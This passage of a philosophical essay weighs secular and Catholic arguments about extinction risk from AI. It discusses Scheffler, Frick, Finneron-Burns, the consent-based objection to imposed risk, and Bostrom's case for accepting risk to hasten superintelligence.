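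Bringing the danger closer removes the religious objection that charity is not owed to people who may never be conceived. It even weakens Barrera's strict rule that the destitute come first. If one living person in ten is destitute, then at a 10 per cent risk the second option saves 3,300 of them in expectation. But the donor is still adding up tiny benefits across billions of people, and even in the last row her gift has only a one in 250,000 chance of changing the outcome. A critic who rejects aggregation, or who thinks prudence forbids staking a thousand lives on such odds, has no reason to change her mind. She could still support a government programme that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, since it would have a one in a thousand chance of preventing the catastrophe.

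### Reasons that do not add up benefits

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, considers how the loss of humanity's future would affect people who were in no danger themselves. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines someone who will live out a normal life but knows that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after her death. In a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that most people would lose heart. Cancer research would seem pointless, as would much political reform and perhaps a good deal of art, because the value of these activities depends partly on others continuing them. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds other reasons to care about future generations, including love of humanity, and contrasts all of his reasons with the utilitarian wish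 to produce as much welfare as possible.

On this view people need successors, but not 10¹⁷ of them, and it is harder to say how many would be enough. Susan Wolf, replying to Scheffler, recalls the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Everybody thinks he is being silly, and she wonders whether despair at an earlier ending would be any more reasonable.

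A Christian can agree with Scheffler about how people would feel in an infertile world without accepting that their work would lose its worth. If Ratzinger is right that nothing good is wasted, a nurse in that world has as much reason as ever to look after her last patients. Religious hope therefore weakens Scheffler's argument but doesn't defeat it, because much of what believers do, such as founding schools and handing on the faith, is for people who come later.

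In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick tries to explain why it matters that there be people at all. This seems hard to explain if, as many philosophers think, nobody has a reason to create a person just because she would be happy. Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, as the bearer of language, moral thought, art and science, and that valuing something of this sort involves wanting it to continue. Similarly, someone who cares about tigers wants the species to survive but need not want as many tigers as possible.

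Of the secular arguments, this is the easiest for a Catholic to accept, since it closely resembles Riedener's claim about what the universe would lose. Catholics would have to watch how people used it, because someone who values humanity as something to preserve could forget Leo XIV's warning against sacrificing vulnerable people for the species. It is also unclear how much weight Frick's reason should have. A donor who accepts it would value survival beyond the lives of the living, but would still have to judge whether survival is worth the thousand.

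On Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's contractualist account, only harms to existing people can make extinction wrong. She excludes Frick's consideration because a principle can be rejected only on behalf of someone who would bear a burden under it. People who are never conceived bear no burden, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a burden to anyone in particular. She can still count the despair that Scheffler describes, because living people would suffer it. Her account offers little objection to a painless, voluntary extinction, but if an AI system killed everyone, 8.3 billion people would have a complaint. Catholics can accept this as an account of what people owe one another and add that they also owe something to God.

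### Risk imposed without consent

In an interview for The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz compares technology executives to bankers before the 2008 crisis. She says the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. Her remark points to an argument that doesn't depend on the value of future generations or on adding up expected harms. If a company exposes a farmer in Malawi to a 1 per cent chance of death without asking her, it wrongs her even if the danger passes.

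Taken strictly, the argument forbids too much, because drivers and power stations also endanger people who never agreed to it. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be put at risk unless the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic can pass this test, since the people it endangers also depend on it. AI development might pass if its benefits reached the farmer and she had some say in the rules. At present she has only the developers' word that she will benefit, and nobody has offered her a say.

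The argument from consent fits the Catholic idea of dignity as a limit and Leo's wish that communities take part in decisions about technology. Catholics would add that consent isn't enough. Aquinas regards life as a gift from God that people may not throw away, so even a unanimous vote could not make a reckless gamble right. Like Riedener's argument about pride, the argument from consent applies to those who create the danger, so it doesn't affect the donor's choice.

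### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Counting only people now alive does not always favour caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets future generations aside and argues that existing people may do best to accept a large risk. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and so live another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everybody at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

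(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day as things are.

That first model offers only a choice between launching now and never. In later models, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, and the best delay is usually years, not decades. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the system is soon safe, or very slow, because waiting gains little. In many of his scenarios, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years to test it before full deployment.

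The 97 per cent limit depends on success adding 1,360 years to people's lives. If it added only 20, the same formula would give a limit of 33 per cent. The limit also falls if people value additional years less the more they already have, and Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off brings the best launch date forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. A Catholic who reads the option for the poor as a numerical weight would seem to have to agree. But Bostrom assumes that the treatments reach everyone alive. People still die for lack of a bednet, so the poor have reason to doubt this, and he leaves most questions about who would benefit outside the paper. A Catholic who instead reads the option as taking the standpoint of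 the poor would have to ask those questions.

Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds the accelerationist position of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on the forum LessWrong called the paper a correct calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. The paper states that it does not on its own imply any policy.

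Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises another objection. Surgeons need the patient's consent, but here a few companies would be operating on 8.3 billion people, some of whom would refuse. Bostrom could correctly reply that delay is also imposed on people who would rather take the chance. That is a reason to make the decision publicly, but it doesn't give any company the right to decide for everyone.

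Bostrom lists theology among the "arcane" matters he sets aside. A believer can't do that, because she doesn't see death as simply the loss of all further life. In *Spe salvi*, Benedict XVI granted that people want to put off death as long as possible, but thought that endless earthly life would become unbearable. Christians can welcome cures for disease and still refuse to risk every living person's life for a longer lifespan.

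### What goes missing without the future

Longtermists have more reason to accept a delay in developing superintelligence than Bostrom does when he counts only people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means 62 million more deaths if superintelligence would have prevented all of them. If only people alive today count, the delay is justified as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.75 of a percentage point. If Riedener's 10¹⁷ future lives count, a reduction of one in 1.6 billion is enough. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that such reasoning could justify very long delays.

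For someone who counts only the living, extinction also loses most of its priority over lesser disasters. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars far greater than that between peace and the first war. If only the living count, the second war is about 1 per cent worse than the first. Someone who holds this view should be indifferent between removing a 1 per cent chance of extinction and removing a 2 per cent chance of a plague that kills half the world. AI could still come first on grounds of cost, but only after being compared with pandemics and nuclear war on equal terms. Most of the itemised spending in Shulman and Thornley's package is for biological threats, and at most $10 billion of about $320 billion is for AI.

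Frick and Riedener can explain why the deaths of the last 1 per cent of humanity would matter so much. Neither gives a number that would let a government weigh those deaths against a loss that is sure to happen, and a religious critic may well be content with that. Cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today also misses a tyranny that starts mildly and becomes harsh after they die. The popes' principle of solidarity between generations does better here, because it protects people who will be born whether or not the tyranny arises.

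Some precautions are hard to justify without concern for later generations. One example is refuges built to help civilisation recover, which do little for the people who pay for them and so will rarely pass a cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments build refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of that concern. A parish could contribute on the same terms, though the option for the poor would still determine which part of its budget the money came from.
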